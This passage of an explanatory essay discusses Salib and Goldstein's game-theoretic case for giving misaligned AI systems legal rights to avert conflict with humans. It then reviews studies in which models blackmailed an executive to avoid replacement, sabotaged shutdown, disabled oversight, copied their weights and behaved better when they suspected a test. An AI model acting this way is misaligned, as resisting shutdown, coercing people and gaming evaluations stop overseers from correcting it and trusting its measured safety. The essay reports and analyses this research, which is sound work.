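Suppose an AI can do $100 worth of research or repair 10 machines in an hour, while a person can do $1 worth of research or repair 2 machines. The AI is better at both jobs, but each repair costs it $10 of lost research and costs the person only 50 cents. If the AI pays the person $5 a repair, the person earns $10 an hour instead of $1, and the AI saves $5 on every machine.

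The same example shows why trade doesn't guarantee anyone a living. The AI will never pay more for a repair than doing the repair itself would cost it in lost research, so the person can earn at most $20 an hour. If chips become so plentiful that an extra hour of AI research is worth only $1, a repair costs the AI 10 cents, and the person can earn at most 20 cents an hour. That is still more than the penny an hour the person's own research is worth, but it won't buy food. Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, because the work of most was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

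Salib and Goldstein recognise that it matters which resource is scarce. If AI systems run short of chips, people could be useful to them, since nobody needs an AI chip to live. If they run short of energy, people compete with them for it. An AI might then take over the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Chips also run on electricity, so the two cases may be hard to separate.

Comparative advantage is a reason to trade rather than not trade, but a conqueror can also take what it wants by force. The Spanish could have bought silver from the Incas, but they conquered them instead. Trade does seem to discourage war between countries, and Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking it with peace as with conflict. But Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war in 1914.

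### A game between humans and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein model the choice between trade and conquest as a game between humans and AI systems. The AI systems are misaligned, can reason strategically, and could win a conflict but are not certain to. Each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacks by humans include shutting an AI down or retraining it, which its owner can lawfully do today.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
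|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AIs, 0 for humans |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 for the AIs, 5,000 for humans | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. The threat of legal punishment would not deter the AIs, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

Salib and Goldstein show that a law against deleting AI systems could make obeying better for the AIs than fighting, if it left them with a payoff of 1,500 when humans exploited them. But a modest change in the payoffs could make this solution fail. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to give the AIs the more than 1,000 they would still need to obey and humans the more than 3,000 they would need to prefer exploiting the AIs to ignoring them. The AIs might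 also doubt that humans would keep a promise that required such a large sacrifice.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A treaty between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. Courts could enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time of its own. The gains from these bargains accumulate. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than a successful attack would be worth.

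The result depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a chance of about 20 per cent a year that the arrangement will collapse is enough to make attacking more attractive, however long the series. The payoffs are only illustrative, but a model that expects its developer to replace it within months has little to gain from future trades.

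Trust also remains a problem because, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, contracts turn the game into a stag hunt. If peaceful trade is worth *X* in total, each side should cooperate only if it thinks the other's chance of cooperating is above 1,000/(*X* − 4,000). That threshold is 99.9 per cent when *X* is 5,001 and 10 per cent when *X* is 14,000. Trade therefore has to be worth far more than a successful attack before nervous players can rely on it.

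Peace could also leave the weaker side with a small share. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. War is worth 40 per cent of the total to each side, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. If the AIs had a 95 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth 76 per cent to them, and they would have no reason to accept a peace that left people more than 24 per cent.

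Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, because they could soon outnumber humans and upset the balance. They also oppose rights to self-improvement and full privacy, and would make the other rights conditional on AI systems not using their wealth to become more dangerous. They accept that the scheme fails against an AI that can win while losing almost nothing.

Their proposal makes the most sense for misaligned systems that people cannot reliably control but could still hurt. For systems that people can control, it might create a new danger by giving AI systems wealth and giving people an incentive to work for them. It also relies on the stronger side continuing to respect the law, and the law did not protect the Cherokee. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that a compromise with AI systems would be nice, but that he wouldn't plan on getting one from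 systems able to defeat us entirely.

### Tests of current models

Researchers test for power-seeking by inventing situations in which a model could gain by breaking the rules. In studies from 2024 that Salib and Goldstein cite, some models slipped deliberate mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the software overseeing them, or copied what appeared to be their own weights to another server.

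Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him 96 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 79 per cent of the time. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates show what models could do under pressure but are a poor guide to how often they would do it in real use.

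Palisade Research told models that their computer would shut down before they had finished a set of simple maths problems. Its 2025 paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* reports that some sabotaged the shutdown, in one case 97 per cent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in the models they tried once the instructions said clearly that shutdown took priority over the task. Those models had apparently resisted in order to finish the task, much as Omohundro predicted, rather than from a survival instinct. Palisade found that some other models resisted even when told not to.

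Training can greatly reduce such behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported the results of training models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information or secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

Evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. Every model in the study of peer preservation sometimes disobeyed users to protect another model, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. Those agents were trying to pass a test, though, and showed no sign of seeking to dominate anyone. The studies use different scenarios, so comparing their rates can't show a trend.

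Falling rates are also hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1 per cent of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent when it wrote that the situation was probably a test. OpenAI and Apollo found that their training made models mention being tested more often, and that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

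Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations it believes are real and 1 per cent of those it believes are tests. If it recognises half of all tests, researchers will measure a rate of 10.5 per cent. If a later version recognises 95 per cent of them, they will measure about 2 per cent, although the model's behaviour in real situations hasn't changed. Suspecting that a scenario isn't real can also raise the measured rate, if the model treats the scenario as a story and acts out the plot it expects.

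Even a rate too low for most tests to detect would matter in a large population. If 10 million agents each met one such temptation a day and one in 10,000 gave in, there would be 1,000 incidents a day. Companies and police might cope with 1,000 small, unrelated incidents, but would have much more trouble if the temptation were the same everywhere and the copies gave in together.
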